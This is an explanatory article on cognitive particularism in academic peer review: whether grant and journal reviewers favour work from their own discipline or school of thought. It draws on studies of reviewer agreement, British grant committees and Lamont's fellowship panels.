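# Cognitive particularism: do peer reviewers favour work that resembles their own?

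## What cognitive particularism is

Cognitive particularism is the tendency of peer reviewers to judge research by the standards of their own discipline or school of thought, and so to favour work that resembles their own. A school of thought is a set of researchers within a field who share views on its contested questions and methods. The term comes from Travis and Collins, sociologists who sat in on British grant committees. In peer review, funders and journals ask researchers to assess other researchers' work before deciding whether to fund or publish it. Peer review allocates more than 95% of medical research funding in the UK, according to an estimate in Guthrie, Ghiga and Wooding's *What do we know about grant peer review in the health sciences?* (2018).

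### How reviewers reach a decision

Procedures vary between funders, but the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds biomedical research, illustrates the general process. A few assigned reviewers read each application and score it, on separate criteria and then as a whole, from 1 (best) to 9 (worst). Applications with the worst scores usually go no further. A panel, the group of reviewers who decide together on one set of proposals, then discusses the rest and scores them again. Erosheva, Martinková and Lee (2021), in *When zero may not be zero*, note that panels often rely heavily on the assigned reviewers' reports, so two or three people may in effect decide for the whole panel. Some funders hold no meeting and just average the scores.

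At a journal, an editor sends the manuscript to a few specialists, the referees, who work separately. Each recommends acceptance, revision or rejection in a written report, and the editor decides. Big computer science conferences are somewhere in between. At the 2014 meeting of NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, an "area chair" and at least three reviewers handled each paper, and the area chairs then settled the decisions in video calls with the programme chairs, according to *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (2021).

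Editors and funders ask reviewers to judge some mix of validity (do the methods support the conclusions?), significance (does the result matter to anyone else?) and originality. Validity is supposedly the easiest to judge. *The Social Structure of Consensus in Scientific Review* (Teplitskiy, Acuna and colleagues, 2018) reports that editors of economics journals regard checking a paper's technical correctness as fairly straightforward and judging its importance as "the hardest decision". Originality is hard to pin down too, since humanities scholars tend to look for it in new data or a new broad approach, and social scientists in a new method.

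Grant reviewers have to judge all this before the work is done, and they usually judge the applicant as well. In 1994, reviewers for the Swedish Medical Research Council scored fellowship applications from 0 to 4 on the research question, the methodology and the applicant's competence. *Can Large Language Models Evaluate Grant Proposal Quality?* (Sandström and Thelwall, 2026) reproduces the scales. On one of them, a research question out of line with "the current research frontier" received a 1. Reviewers from rival schools would probably disagree about where that frontier is.

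### Universalism and its opposite

The sociologist Robert Merton gave the classic account of how scientists ought to judge one another. In *The Normative Structure of Science*, Merton (1942) described universalism, the norm that scientists should hold every claim to "preestablished impersonal criteria", regardless of the claimant's race, nationality, religion or class. Particularism is the opposite practice, in which facts about the person influence the verdict. Merton rejected it because "objectivity precludes particularism". He knew that scientists break the norm, as they did during the First World War when they accused colleagues on the enemy side of dishonesty and incompetence. Merton argued that even this lapse presupposed the norm, since national bias is shameful only to people who accept universalism.

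Grant review has never fitted the norm very well. Mitroff and Chubin (1979), in *Peer Review at the NSF*, pointed out that the US National Science Foundation (NSF) expected reviewers to weigh an applicant's track record, which made particularism part of the official reasoning. They thought particularism would matter most for middling proposals. Reviewers tend to agree about the best and the worst, but for those in between, an applicant's employer or doctoral university can influence how they judge the research itself.

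Cognitive particularism means favouring or disfavouring work because of the school or discipline it belongs to, whoever wrote it. Institutional particularism means favouring applicants because of personal ties, employer or status, and its critics call it "old boyism" or cronyism. Most of the argument over particularism has concerned the institutional kind. In a well-known 1997 analysis of Swedish fellowships, for example, Wennerås and Wold found that applicants who shared an affiliation with a reviewer gained 0.22 points on a 0-to-4 scale.

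A hypothetical example shows how cognitive particularism differs from institutional particularism. A fisheries scientist in Norway asks a funder for money to forecast cod stocks with a mathematical model fitted to old catch records. One reviewer, in Chile, builds such models herself. She has never met the applicant, and they have no employer, supervisor or co-author in common. She gives the proposal top marks because she considers the catch records messy but usable and the question the obvious next one to ask. If she would have marked down an equally well-planned proposal from him for trawl surveys as old-fashioned counting, she is favouring his approach regardless of who he is, which is cognitive particularism. If she had praised both proposals because she and the applicant once worked in the same department, that would be institutional particularism.

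A conflict-of-interest rule does not cover the modeller in Chile, and she may not have broken Merton's norm either, since she looked at the content of the work. Merton's impersonal criteria include agreement with "previously confirmed knowledge", and schools of thought differ on what counts as confirmed, so she can sincerely believe she is being objective.

Personal ties and intellectual similarity overlap in real data, because people tend to work with those who think as they do. Teplitskiy and colleagues cite an analysis of millions of biomedical publications in which similar preferences in method were the best predictor of who collaborated with whom. A study that measures only personal ties will therefore also pick up some intellectual similarity. Guthrie and colleagues drew on 105 papers to grade the research on grant review. They found agreement that grant review is open to cronyism but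 conflicting results on cognitive particularism, and the overlap may be part of the reason for this difference.

### Three reasons to favour similar work

Outsiders suspect self-interest first. A reviewer may want to advance a former student or return a favour to a collaborator. Teplitskiy and colleagues argue that nepotism risks the reviewer's reputation, so reviewers should engage in it only when the prize is scarce and the beneficiary is close. This is consistent with an experiment by Balietti and colleagues on the evaluation of creative work, in which reviewers who faced more competition wrote more self-serving reviews. If self-interest is the cause, favouritism should be strong among people with direct ties to the author and fall sharply among everyone else. It should also be weaker where a journal has room for every sound paper, or where reviewers cannot tell who the author is.

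A reviewer with nothing to gain from a paper may still favour it because it suits her tastes. "Significant" and "original" are vague words, and she will naturally interpret them in light of her own work. A modeller, for example, finds a new model exciting. Editors of the biomedical journal *eLife* have said they want papers that are rigorous, insightful "or just beautiful", while granting that beauty is subjective. People who are closer in a social network tend to have more similar tastes, so this kind of favour should fade gradually with distance from the author. It should also shrink, and reviewers should agree more, when an editor tells them to ignore significance and originality and judge only validity.

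That remedy assumes that reviewers agree on what valid work looks like, and they may not. When geologists were arguing over continental drift, the quantitative evidence was widely known, but how far a geologist trusted it depended on which part of the world he or she studied. Similarly, in studies where reviewers score method and significance separately, they agree no more about method than about significance. On this account, the modeller in Chile and a colleague who runs trawl surveys disagree about whether catch records can support a forecast at all, so telling them to judge only validity would not settle the disagreement. If reviewers favour similar work because of shared beliefs about validity, that favour should weaken gradually as the work becomes less like their own, just as favour based on taste does. But it should persist even when reviewers are told to judge only validity, and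 even when there is no competition.

| Reason for the favour | As distance from the author grows | When there is room for every sound paper | When reviewers judge validity alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-interest | Drops away once direct ties end | Shrinks | No clear change |
| Taste on soft criteria | Fades gradually | No clear change | Shrinks, and agreement rises |
| Shared beliefs about validity | Fades gradually | Persists | Persists |

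Most grant competitions have both scarce prizes and soft criteria, so all three reasons can operate together and researchers cannot separate their effects using the data. Teplitskiy and colleagues looked for a setting where they could, and found one in neuroscience manuscripts at the journal *PLOS ONE*.

The table makes the predictions look clearer than they are. Reviewers can ignore an instruction to judge validity alone. Self-interest may also extend beyond personal ties. If funders come to see modelling as the way to study cod, the modeller in Chile can expect more citations and grants, even if she never meets the applicant. This self-interest would also fade gradually, and it would count as cognitive particularism because she would be supporting the school of thought rather than the applicant.

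### The missing measure of true quality

Suppose the modeller scores the cod proposal 4 out of 4 and the trawl surveyor scores it 2. The modeller was too kind if the proposal deserves a 2, the surveyor was too harsh if it deserves a 4, and both were wrong if it deserves a 3. The gap is two points in every case, so we can't tell from the gap alone who made the mistake. Teplitskiy and colleagues concede this about their own data. Such a comparison can show at most that somebody's score is wrong, and even that assumes the proposal has a single true value.

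Erosheva and colleagues state that neither grant review nor journal review has an accepted "gold standard" of quality. Quality is hard to judge even in a finished paper. Boudreau argues in *Field Experiments in the Science of Science* (2026) that referees do not normally rerun an experiment or reanalyse the data; they judge whether the work looks plausible and careful, and it can take years of replication and criticism to establish whether a result was correct.

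Citations are the usual substitute, but a weak one. Critics object that citation counts miss novelty and rigour. The counts also have the same problem, since a large school of thought can cite its own members more often than a small one can. In addition, a rejected grant proposal often never becomes a project, and then leaves no results to count. Guthrie and colleagues found several studies in which panels' rankings had no association with the later citation record of the research, and a couple in which the association was weak.

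Researchers can hold quality constant without measuring it by comparing close and distant reviewers of the same piece of work. This matters because editors and funders do not assign work to reviewers at random. If editors tend to send better manuscripts to reviewers close to the authors, those reviewers will give higher average scores even if they favour no one.

### How far reviewers agree

Inter-rater reliability measures how far reviewers of the same work agree beyond chance, where 0 is chance and 1 is full agreement. It is low in journal peer review. *A Reliability-Generalization Study of Journal Peer Reviews* (Bornmann, Mutz and Daniel, 2010) pooled 48 studies covering 19,443 manuscripts and found an average intraclass correlation, a common measure of reliability, of 0.34. This means that roughly a third of the variation in scores reflected differences between manuscripts that reviewers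 agreed on, and the rest reflected disagreement. The average Cohen's kappa, another measure, was 0.17. If chance alone would make two referees agree on 50 manuscripts in 100, a kappa of 0.17 means that they agree on 58 or 59.

Grant reviewers agree with each other about as poorly. In the studies that Erosheva and colleagues list, the reliability of a single reviewer's score ranges from 0.00 to 0.41. The largest, *Heterogeneity of Inter-Rater Reliabilities of Grant Peer Reviews and Its Determinants* (Mutz, Bornmann and Daniel, 2012), covered 8,329 Austrian proposals and found a reliability of 0.26. Averaging several reviewers' scores raises reliability, to 0.50 for the Austrian proposals, which had just under three reviewers each.

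The zero at the bottom of that range comes from 25 NIH proposals, and other writers have used it as proof that grant review is arbitrary. It is mostly a product of the sample. Reliability is a ratio:

$$\text{reliability} = \frac{B}{B + W}$$

where B is the variance between proposals and W is the variance from reviewers' disagreement about each one. Say B is 1 and W is 2, which gives 0.33. All 25 proposals had already won funding, so they were all good and differed little. If B falls to 0.1 while reviewers disagree exactly as much as before, reliability falls to about 0.05. On complete sets of applications to two American agencies, Erosheva and colleagues found reliability well above zero.

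Even a real lack of agreement between reviewers would not show bias. Careless or hurried reviewers can disagree without favouring anyone. Careful reviewers can too, if an editor has deliberately picked a statistician and a field specialist who notice different faults, or if two reviewers weigh originality against feasibility differently. Lee (2012), in *A Kuhnian Critique of Psychometric Research on Peer Review*, argued that some disagreement of this kind is proper, and that nobody can say how much of the total it makes up until someone studies what reviewers disagree about.

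Chance also accounts for some alarming results. *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary as the Field Has Grown?* (2023) reports that when the organisers of NeurIPS sent a sample of submissions to two separate committees in 2021, each rejected about half (50.6%) of the papers that the other accepted. The experiment doesn't show which papers benefited from chance. In a study published in 1982, the psychologists Peters and Ceci resubmitted published articles to the journals that had printed them, under invented names from obscure institutions. Reviewers assessed nine of the articles, and the journals rejected eight. Boudreau points out that these journals turned away about 80% of submissions anyway. At that rate, they would reject around seven of nine articles even with no prejudice against unknown authors.

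High agreement between reviewers doesn't rule out cognitive particularism either. If a funder picks only modellers to review the cod proposal, their scores may match almost perfectly, and the proposal for trawl surveys will lose every time. To detect cognitive particularism, a researcher has to know which school each reviewer belongs to, or at least how far the reviewer's own work is from the work under review, and then check whether the scores change with that distance.

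## British grant committees observed by Travis and Collins

In the 1980s the Science and Engineering Research Council (SERC) paid for much of the physics, chemistry and engineering research in British universities. Its committees used referees' written reports to help them choose which proposals to fund. Travis and Collins observed some of these committees and, based on what they saw, argued in *New Light on Old Boys* (1991) that critics of peer review were worrying about the less important kind of favouritism.

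### The dispute over old boys

By 1991 sociologists had been arguing for about twenty years over whether peer review was fair. Most of them compared the awards with the applicants' age, sex, race or employer. *Fairness as Appropriateness* (Mallard, Lamont and Guetzkow, 2009) summarises this work, much of it by the sociologist Stephen Cole and his colleagues. Overall, these sociologists found that reviewers followed Merton's norm of universalism more often than they broke it.

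Teplitskiy and colleagues cite a 1985 survey in which nearly 40% of applicants for US National Cancer Institute grants called the institute's review system an "old boys' network", and more than 30% thought that reviewers stole applicants' ideas.

Mitroff and Chubin had already complained that Cole included no interviews, which might have shown how much an applicant's standing affected a reviewer's judgement of quality. They also suspected that a large sample could hide differences between reviewers. People whom psychologists called "high differentiators" notice fine distinctions between individuals, so they tend to think it matters who does the research, while "low differentiators" see one investigator as much like another. Mitroff and Chubin wanted someone to give both groups the same proposals and compare their ratings. The experiment is sensible, but it would still have tested how reviewers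 respond to the applicant as a person.

Travis and Collins thought this debate had focused on the less interesting part of the problem. In a passage that Mallard and colleagues quote, they wrote that "many scientists are most concerned about the process of evaluation", while the literature dealt with "nonscientific influences such as politics, friendship networks, or common institutional positions". Cole and two co-authors had come close to the more interesting part in 1981, when they guessed that most disagreement between reviewers came from "real and legitimate differences of opinion among experts" about what good science is. They offered this as a fairly reassuring explanation, but it is less reassuring if the experts on one side of such a difference decide what the other side may study.

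### Favours to friends and favours to a school

Travis and Collins mainly argued that old boyism, as people then understood it, would have little effect on the overall direction of science, and that cognitive particularism matters more. The cod example from the previous section, with some invented numbers, shows why this could be true.

Suppose the fisheries funder has 20 grants to give and receives 50 equally good proposals, 30 for mathematical models and 20 for trawl surveys. Impartial reviewers would on average fund 12 models and 8 surveys. Suppose also that ten of the applicants, six modellers and four surveyors, are friends of the reviewers, and that the reviewers fund all ten. The other ten grants go to the 40 strangers, and on average six of those are for models and four for surveys. Impartial reviewers would have funded only four of the friends on average, so the favouritism unfairly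 takes six grants from strangers, but the funder still pays for 12 models and 8 surveys on average.

If the reviewers are all modellers who prefer any model to an equally good survey, all 20 grants go to models. The effect may also grow over time, because surveyors without grants publish less and train fewer students, which leaves the funder with fewer surveyors to call on as reviewers.

The example assumes that the reviewers' friends belong to both schools in the same proportion as everyone else. This is doubtful because personal ties and intellectual similarity overlap so much. If all ten friends are modellers, the 20 other modellers and the 20 surveyors split the remaining ten grants evenly, and the funder funds 15 models and 5 surveys in total.

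| What the reviewers do | Grants for models | Grants for surveys |
|---|---|---|
| Choose impartially | 12 | 8 |
| Fund ten friends, six modellers and four surveyors | 12 | 8 |
| Fund ten friends, all of them modellers | 15 | 5 |
| Prefer modelling itself | 20 | 0 |

Cronyism can therefore also change the direction of science, to the extent that friends think alike and most reviewers come from one school. Favouring the school directly still has a larger effect, because it helps every modeller, including those no reviewer has met. This seems enough to support the comparison between the two kinds of favouritism, but probably not the claim that cronyism has little effect.

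The argument also covers only the direction of research. The proposals in the example are equally good, so favouring a friend does science no harm. If the friend's proposal is worse than the stranger's, cronyism wastes money even when the balance between the schools doesn't change. In either case, an applicant who loses to someone's former student has a grievance.

### Camps in the committee room

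Teplitskiy and colleagues quote two episodes from the observed meetings, in which the committees were judging physics grants. Committee members thought it crucial to know which camp, or school of thought, a referee came from, and they shared this information with each other rather than taking the referees' reports at face value.

In one case, a committee member said of the referees' reports, "It's a club . . . it doesn't move with the times much." In the other, every report on a proposal came from a single camp. A member objected that the referees all "belonged to a mutual admiration society" and asked the organisers to get more reports.

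That physicists talked like this is of some interest because people often suppose that the natural sciences have settled their methods and that only the humanities and social sciences divide into schools. Figures on agreement between reviewers give little support to this view. In one review of NSF grant competitions that Teplitskiy and colleagues cite, inter-rater reliability was lower for chemical dynamics (0.18) than for economics (0.37).

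The episodes are evidence that committee members, who knew the field, believed in cognitive particularism and expected referees to praise work from the referees' own camp. The episodes are weaker evidence that referees actually did so. Three referees from one camp may praise a proposal because it is excellent. The member who asked for more reports could not have known whether the praise reflected the proposal's quality or the referees' loyalty to their camp, which is presumably why the member asked.

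They are also evidence that a committee can catch the problem. The request for further reports was a reasonable remedy. Suppose three referees each add one point to any proposal from their own camp, on top of some random error. Averaging more reports from that camp would reduce the random error, but the average would stay one point too high. If the organisers instead add two referees who give no such bonus, the average of the five is only 0.6 points too high, and the committee can see whether the outsiders disagree.

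The remedy depends on somebody on the committee knowing who belongs to which camp. Grant committees often cover a large field, and members differ a lot in how well they know each part of it. A member who had never heard of the "mutual admiration society" would have seen several specialists agreeing, and would probably have found that persuasive.

The "club" remark is harder to interpret. A member who says that a club doesn't move with the times could be warning colleagues that its referees are too generous to each other, or could be expressing a low opinion of its research. In that case, if the committee marks the proposal down, it does so because of the school the proposal belongs to, which is also cognitive particularism, by the committee against the referees' camp. An outsider would need to know whether the club's physics was out of date to tell a correction from a prejudice, and physicists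 from different camps would presumably disagree about that.

It is also unclear which of the reasons for favouring similar work applied. Teplitskiy and colleagues cite the episodes as examples of reviewers interpreting soft criteria, such as significance, to suit their own tastes. "Doesn't move with the times" sounds like a complaint about significance, but a "mutual admiration society" could just as easily come from shared beliefs about validity, or from self-interest.

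Unlike score sheets, observation reveals the reasons reviewers give. A table of marks would have shown several high scores for the second proposal but nothing about the camp. However, people talk more readily about other people's camps than about their own. A physicist who prefers a proposal because it resembles her own work will most likely call it excellent. Observing meetings is therefore a good way to collect suspicions of particularism, but a less good way to detect particularism itself. Mallard and colleagues, who relied mainly on interviews for their study of panels, add that an observer's account of a meeting is a reconstruction too.

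### Where the effect should be largest

Travis and Collins wrote that cognitive particularism depends on "cognitive boundaries within and between scientific specialties and disciplines" (quoted in Wang and Sandström, 2014, *Defining the Role of Cognitive Distance in the Peer Review Process*). On this account, reviewers in a specialty without rival camps would have no camp to favour, and the effect should be largest where a boundary separates the applicant from most of the reviewers.

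Wang and Sandström expect interdisciplinary proposals to suffer most, because funders struggle to find suitable reviewers for them. They also expect the effect to be stronger in grant committees than at journals. An editor can pick referees for each manuscript, for instance from its list of references. A standing committee has perhaps six or seven members who serve for years, and a field may contain more lines of research than that, so some applicants will have nobody on the committee who works as they do.

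The bias is also likely to affect new and alternative approaches, because Wang and Sandström describe it as one that scientists with mainstream views hold against them. The SERC episodes fit this description only in part. Both concern camps with enough members to supply a full set of referees' reports, and committee members worried that such a camp would get too much. A new approach with two or three adherents has too few sympathetic referees to write the reports, and a committee that asks for further opinions will get them from people outside the approach.

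Researchers who study the same subject can also belong to opposing schools. Wang and Sandström give the example of classical and Keynesian economists, whose schools are very far apart. A reviewer who works on the applicant's exact topic may therefore belong to the rival school. Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues (2016), in *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier*, describe how reviewers who want to protect an orthodox theory may be harsher on research that is close to their own but contradicts it, whereas "cognitive cronyism" would make them kinder to close research that agrees with them. Both are cognitive particularism, but they affect the score in opposite ways, so predicting it requires knowing the reviewer's school as well as their closeness to the topic.

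### How common and how harmful

Wang and Sandström complain that the fieldwork produced no clear conclusions, since Travis and Collins neither said how widespread cognitive cronyism is nor specified how much damage it might do. The criticism is fair, but Travis and Collins offered their observations as illustrations, and two remarks from real meetings are enough for that purpose. The remarks establish that committee members in at least one science thought in terms of camps and acted on it.

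The criticism is more damaging to the claim that cognitive particularism is more important than cronyism. That claim compares two effects, and the committee episodes measure neither. In the cod example, the preference for modelling matters more because the invented reviewers apply it to every proposal. If real reviewers favoured their school by a tenth of a point and their friends by a whole point, cronyism could easily matter more, even for the direction of research.

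Wang and Sandström also report that Travis and Collins measured cognitive similarity by departmental status and social position. These measures would be awkward for the argument, because two physicists in high-status departments may belong to rival camps, and two from the same camp may work in very different places. Using status as a proxy for school of thought would mix up the two kinds of particularism that Travis and Collins set out to separate. Later researchers have instead compared what reviewers and applicants publish and cite.

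*Non-Financial Conflicts of Interest in Academic Grant Evaluation* (2012) gives some evidence of how common people think the problem is. It reports interviews with 98 people involved in a French competition for hospital research grants. Half of them (49) had experienced or suspected a "disciplinary" conflict of interest, against 28 for rivalry or cronyism. Applicants reported disciplinary conflicts about as often as the programme's internal reviewers did (15 of 33 against 17 of 38), and external reviewers reported them most often (17 of 27), so these complaints did not come mainly from disappointed applicants. Applicants reported rivalry or cronyism considerably more often than internal reviewers did (11 of 33 against 7 of 38).

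These are still perceptions, and a disciplinary conflict of interest need not involve a school of thought. But they suggest that the SERC members were not unusual in worrying about where a referee came from, and that this worry may be more common than worry about friends.

To find out how often camps changed a decision, an observer would have to record every proposal a committee discussed, including those where nobody mentioned a camp. The observer would also need each referee's school of thought, the scores before and after discussion, and the final decision. Few funders would allow such access. Mallard and colleagues had permission to study some of the NSF's panels in the social and behavioural sciences until its lawyers refused them access under the Privacy Act.

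## How Lamont's fellowship panelists recognised excellence

Five other American funders were more welcoming and let Michèle Lamont, a Harvard sociologist and one of Mallard's co-authors, interview the academics who awarded their fellowships and, in a few cases, watch them at work. Her book, *How Professors Think* (Lamont, 2009), describes what people in different disciplines mean when they call a proposal excellent. Some panelists frankly admitted to her that they liked proposals that resembled their own work or lives.

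### Twelve panels and 81 interviews

Over two years, Lamont and her colleagues studied twelve multidisciplinary panels that awarded fellowships in the social sciences and humanities. The panels worked for five funders: the American Council of Learned Societies (ACLS), the Social Science Research Council, the Woodrow Wilson National Fellowship Foundation, a Society of Fellows at a leading university, and a social science foundation that stayed anonymous.

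*What Is Originality in the Humanities and the Social Sciences?* (Guetzkow, Lamont and Mallard, 2004) uses the ACLS to show how most of these competitions worked. Two scholars from the applicant's general field first scored and commented on each proposal, and about half were eliminated on that basis. Panels of five or six people then read about 60 proposals each and met to choose the winners. The funders suggested criteria such as significance and feasibility but did not define or weight them, and panelists were free to ignore them. Only the Woodrow Wilson programme mentioned originality in its guidelines, but panelists brought it up more than any other criterion, 240 times compared with 212 for clarity.

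Lamont's study included 81 interviews, but only 52 of the people interviewed evaluated proposals. Guetzkow and colleagues report that 66 of the interviews were with 49 panelists, 17 of whom served in both years and were interviewed twice. The other 15 were with panel chairs and with programme officers, the funders' staff who run the competitions. Three of the chairs also judged proposals and gave five of those 15 interviews, which brings the total to 71 interviews with 52 evaluators. Other published accounts differ. *Beyond blind faith* (Lamont, Mallard and Guetzkow, 2006) refers to "81 interviews with panelists", and Lamont wrote in History News Network's *How Do Historians Think?* that she had interviewed 81 scholars. A reviewer of *How Professors Think* at the anthropology blog Savage Minds put the number of interviews at around 90. Taking 81 as the number of panelists overstates the sample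 by more than half.

The Savage Minds reviewer also called the book an ethnography, a word that usually implies long first-hand observation of a group. "Interview study with some observation" would be more accurate, because the researchers observed only three of the twelve panels. For the other nine they relied on interviews of about 90 minutes with panelists, chairs and programme officers, generally by phone and within a few days or weeks of the meeting. It probably helped that the interviewer was a senior scholar who had sat on such panels, and that she promised anonymity. But panelists may still have misremembered a meeting, or described it in a way that protected their reputation for fairness.

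At the three panels they observed, the researchers took notes and then asked panelists about particular arguments they had made. Guetzkow and colleagues report "a remarkable continuity" between the criteria panelists used in meetings and those they described by phone, though they leave the detailed comparison out of the paper. This is decent evidence that panelists did not invent new criteria for the interviewer, but weaker evidence that those criteria drove their decisions, since a panelist can give the same respectable reason in both places.

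Interviews do have one advantage over Travis and Collins's observations, in which committee members talked about other people's camps. Lamont could ask panelists about themselves: which proposals they had argued for, how they differed from the other panelists, and how they recognised excellence in their own and their students' work.

### What counts as original

The word "original" meant different things to different panelists. Guetzkow and colleagues went through the interviews and found 217 places where someone described work as original. They sorted these by the aspect of the work that was supposed to be new, and compared the humanities, history and the social sciences. (They kept history separate because historians themselves disagree about which side they belong on.)

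| What was new about the work | Humanities | History | Social sciences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approach | 33% | 43% | 18% |
| Data | 21% | 10% | 6% |
| Theory | 18% | 18% | 19% |
| Topic | 15% | 10% | 19% |
| Method | 4% | 8% | 27% |
| Neglected region or period | 6% | 5% | 7% |
| Results | 3% | 7% | 3% |

An "approach" here is broader than a method and covers the question a researcher asks or the angle they take, such as a feminist reading of Camus. "Method" covers research design and technique. The groups differed most over method, which accounted for 27% of the social scientists' mentions and 4% of the humanists'. New theory, which sociologists of science had treated as a main form of originality, was about equally common in all three groups.

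These are percentages of mentions, although the paper sometimes describes them as percentages of panelists. A humanist who praised new data five times would count five times. The differences are statistically significant (χ² = 34.23 with 12 degrees of freedom, p < 0.001), but the test assumes that mentions are independent, and several mentions from one person are not. Guetzkow and colleagues acknowledge this, call the findings suggestive, and report that regressions intended to correct for it gave similar results.

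Guetzkow and colleagues raise a second problem in a footnote, and it matters more for cognitive particularism. Panelists may have read more proposals from their own group of disciplines. A social scientist who reads many proposals with clever research designs will talk about research design a lot, even if a proposal about a newly discovered diary would have pleased her just as much. Guetzkow and colleagues think the figures still reveal what each group values, because the proposals come from the same disciplines as the panelists. That seems reasonable for describing disciplines, but the table can't show how a social scientist and a humanist would have judged the same proposal.

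Panelists could also use the same word to mean different things, which could hide a disagreement. By "data" social scientists generally meant sets of numbers, while humanists meant novels, paintings or films. Historians meant archival documents, and usually called them "evidence". An English scholar praised an applicant for planning to combine legal research, ethnography and the history of art, but said little about how the applicant would do it. A political scientist who admired a proposal's method explained that it compared regional variation across precincts. Social scientists often worried about a proposal's hypotheses, whereas none of the humanists and hardly any of the historians did.

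Guetzkow and colleagues tentatively suggest that this reflects how the disciplines produce knowledge. Literary scholars tend to begin with a text and build an interpretation from it, so an unread text is an opportunity. Social scientists tend to begin with a question, such as how social movements affect the welfare state, so they value a design that could answer it.

### Historians, economists, English scholars and philosophers

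Suppose a historian applies for a fellowship to compare how two cod ports, one in Norway and one in Newfoundland, survived a run of bad catches in the 1890s. She plans to use harbour records that nobody has studied. How good her proposal looks will depend a lot on who reads it.

Historians told Lamont that they largely agree about quality. In History News Network, she attributes this to a shared idea of good craftsmanship, which one of them described as "careful archival work". They do not need to share a theory to agree. A European historian told her that theory was "useful, but not paramount". Another said that history had no dominant group of cultural theorists ready to dismiss narrowly empirical work, and that the field's middle was "pretty big, pretty calm".

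Economists agree with each other about as much as historians do, but their agreement is based on mathematical formalism. According to University Affairs' *Peering behind the curtain of peer review*, they have clear views about "who is above the line and who is below the line". An economist might admire the harbour records but still ask what model they are supposed to test.

English scholars had much more trouble saying what they look for. "In English today anything goes", said one panelist quoted in n+1's *Rate Your Professors*. English proposals now cover subjects as varied as sixteenth-century bookbinding and reality television, and panelists from other disciplines criticised them for not handling documents as a historian would. Only one interviewee tried to name a method specific to English. She suggested that English scholars are "good readers" of historical documents, then wondered whether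 historians might read them better.

Philosophers, by contrast, were confident of their standards but could not convince others of them. An interview with Lamont excerpted in *Michèle Lamont on Philosophers* (Harry, 2009) calls philosophy "a problem discipline", and programme officers saw it the same way. Philosophers prize logic and rigour, tend to think their field is more demanding than others, and do not believe that outsiders are qualified to judge it. Panelists from other disciplines often put this down to misplaced superiority. Philosophers also work on very old problems, which is awkward in a competition where almost everyone wants originality. Guetzkow and colleagues quote one who saw his contribution as giving familiar positions "new points of emphasis and detail". According to n+1, a geographer found the philosophy proposals "absolutely unintelligible". At one meeting, a foundation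 official asked the panel to be a little more lenient towards them.

The disciplines also differ over where quality lies. Lamont writes in History News Network that economists think it is in the proposal and the reviewer's job is to detect it. Scholars in more interpretive fields think reviewers help to create it. They see themselves as connoisseurs whose years of reading let them recognise what is new and promising, and they don't think this subjectivity contaminates their judgement. Lamont's own position is closer to theirs. In *Inside the Sausage Factory* (Lamont, 2010), a reply to commentators on the book, she argues that excellence comes about when evaluators interpret the proposal and persuade each other, and does not reside in the proposal itself.

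These beliefs probably affect how a panelist thinks about cognitive particularism. If quality is a fact about the proposal, favouring similar work is a mistake, but an economist who believes she is detecting quality has little reason to suspect herself of it. A connoisseur is more likely to admit that his tastes influence his verdict, but he may also think the funder invited him for those tastes. The interviews don't show which of the two favours similar work more. The connoisseur would look worse in an interview just because he is more willing to talk about it.

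The evidence for these four portraits is also thin in places. Only two of the panelists were economists, and only two were philosophers. n+1's reviewer notes that Lamont relied more on other scholars' writings in this chapter than elsewhere. The reviewer also objects that what academics say about their discipline can differ from what they do. English scholars who told Lamont that their field had no agreed terms also said that they and their colleagues always agreed when grading students. The portraits are therefore better evidence of how academics describe their disciplines than of how a typical economist or philosopher scores a proposal.

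Historians reportedly received the largest share of the awards in several competitions. Lamont mentions as possible reasons the very large number of applications from historians, the presence of historians on every panel, and their agreement about quality. The number of applications could explain the result without favouritism. For example, if historians submitted 40 of 100 proposals and won 8 of 20 fellowships, they could receive more fellowships than any other discipline while succeeding at exactly the average rate. Without success rates, we can't tell how much each reason contributed.

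### Proposals that resembled the panelist

Homophily is the tendency to prefer people or things similar to oneself. One panelist described excellence as "what looks most like you". *Favouritism and Peer Review* (2009), a post on a philosophy blog, reproduces a passage in which Lamont lists several more cases. An anthropologist supported a proposal on songbirds and explained that songbirds had charmed her on a recent trip to Tucson. An English scholar connected his or her liking for a proposal on the body to having been an elite tennis player in high school. A historian who compared cultures in his own work said he favoured proposals that did the same. Another panelist opposed a proposal on Viagra and linked her opposition to being a lesbian.

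These admissions are striking, but they are admissions of different things, and most of them are not cognitive particularism.

The proposal on the two cod ports can help separate them. Suppose a historian on the panel gives it top marks. She may do so because she grew up in a fishing town and enjoys reading about cod. She should then like an economist's mathematical model of the cod trade just as much, and an equally good history of two monasteries less. The songbirds and the tennis are also examples of liking a topic, since neither a trip to Tucson nor a high school sport makes anyone a member of a discipline or a school of thought.

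Alternatively, she may like the proposal because it rests on untouched archives. She would then welcome the monasteries too, if the records were as good. This is her discipline's standard, and she can reasonably apply it to a history proposal. The panels had an informal rule, which Lamont calls cognitive contextualization, that panelists should judge a proposal by the standards of its own discipline. Applying her standard becomes cognitive particularism if she marks down the economist's model because it uses no archives.

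Or she may belong to a school of historians who think that studying one place on its own explains very little. She would then prefer the study of two ports to an equally well documented study of one, although both are about cod and use archives. This preference favours a school within history, so it would disadvantage other historians as well as economists. The comparative historian in Lamont's list comes closest to this, but he may just enjoy comparative projects more, without thinking that other historians are doing history badly. In that case, his interest in comparison wouldn't reflect a school of thought.

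An economist whom Guetzkow and colleagues interviewed thought that the idea of studying a certain topic was "cool", but that the applicant's "cultural studies jargon" was "extremely uncool" and "very faddish". The economist liked the topic but disliked the applicant's school of thought. This is better evidence of cognitive particularism than the songbirds are, though it shows a reviewer disfavouring a distant school, not favouring a close one. The jargon may also really have been empty. An English scholar, who presumably had more sympathy for cultural theory, complained similarly about applicants who mention the theorist Homi Bhabha to look sophisticated.

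In about 41% of the passages about originality or its absence, panelists linked the work to the applicant's moral character, calling original applicants courageous or independent and unoriginal ones lazy or trendy. This could make a preference between schools harder to notice, because a panelist who thinks a rival school is a fashion may see a low mark as a stand against conformity.

The demand for originality could also work against homophily. One historian reacted "very strongly" against dissertation projects that were spin-offs of the supervisor's work. A sociologist complained about the "tremendous inertia" with which academics reproduce their advisers' projects and theories. If panelists act on these objections, even reviewers who belong to a school may mark down a student who follows it closely. But reviewers may be quicker to notice imitation in schools they don't like.

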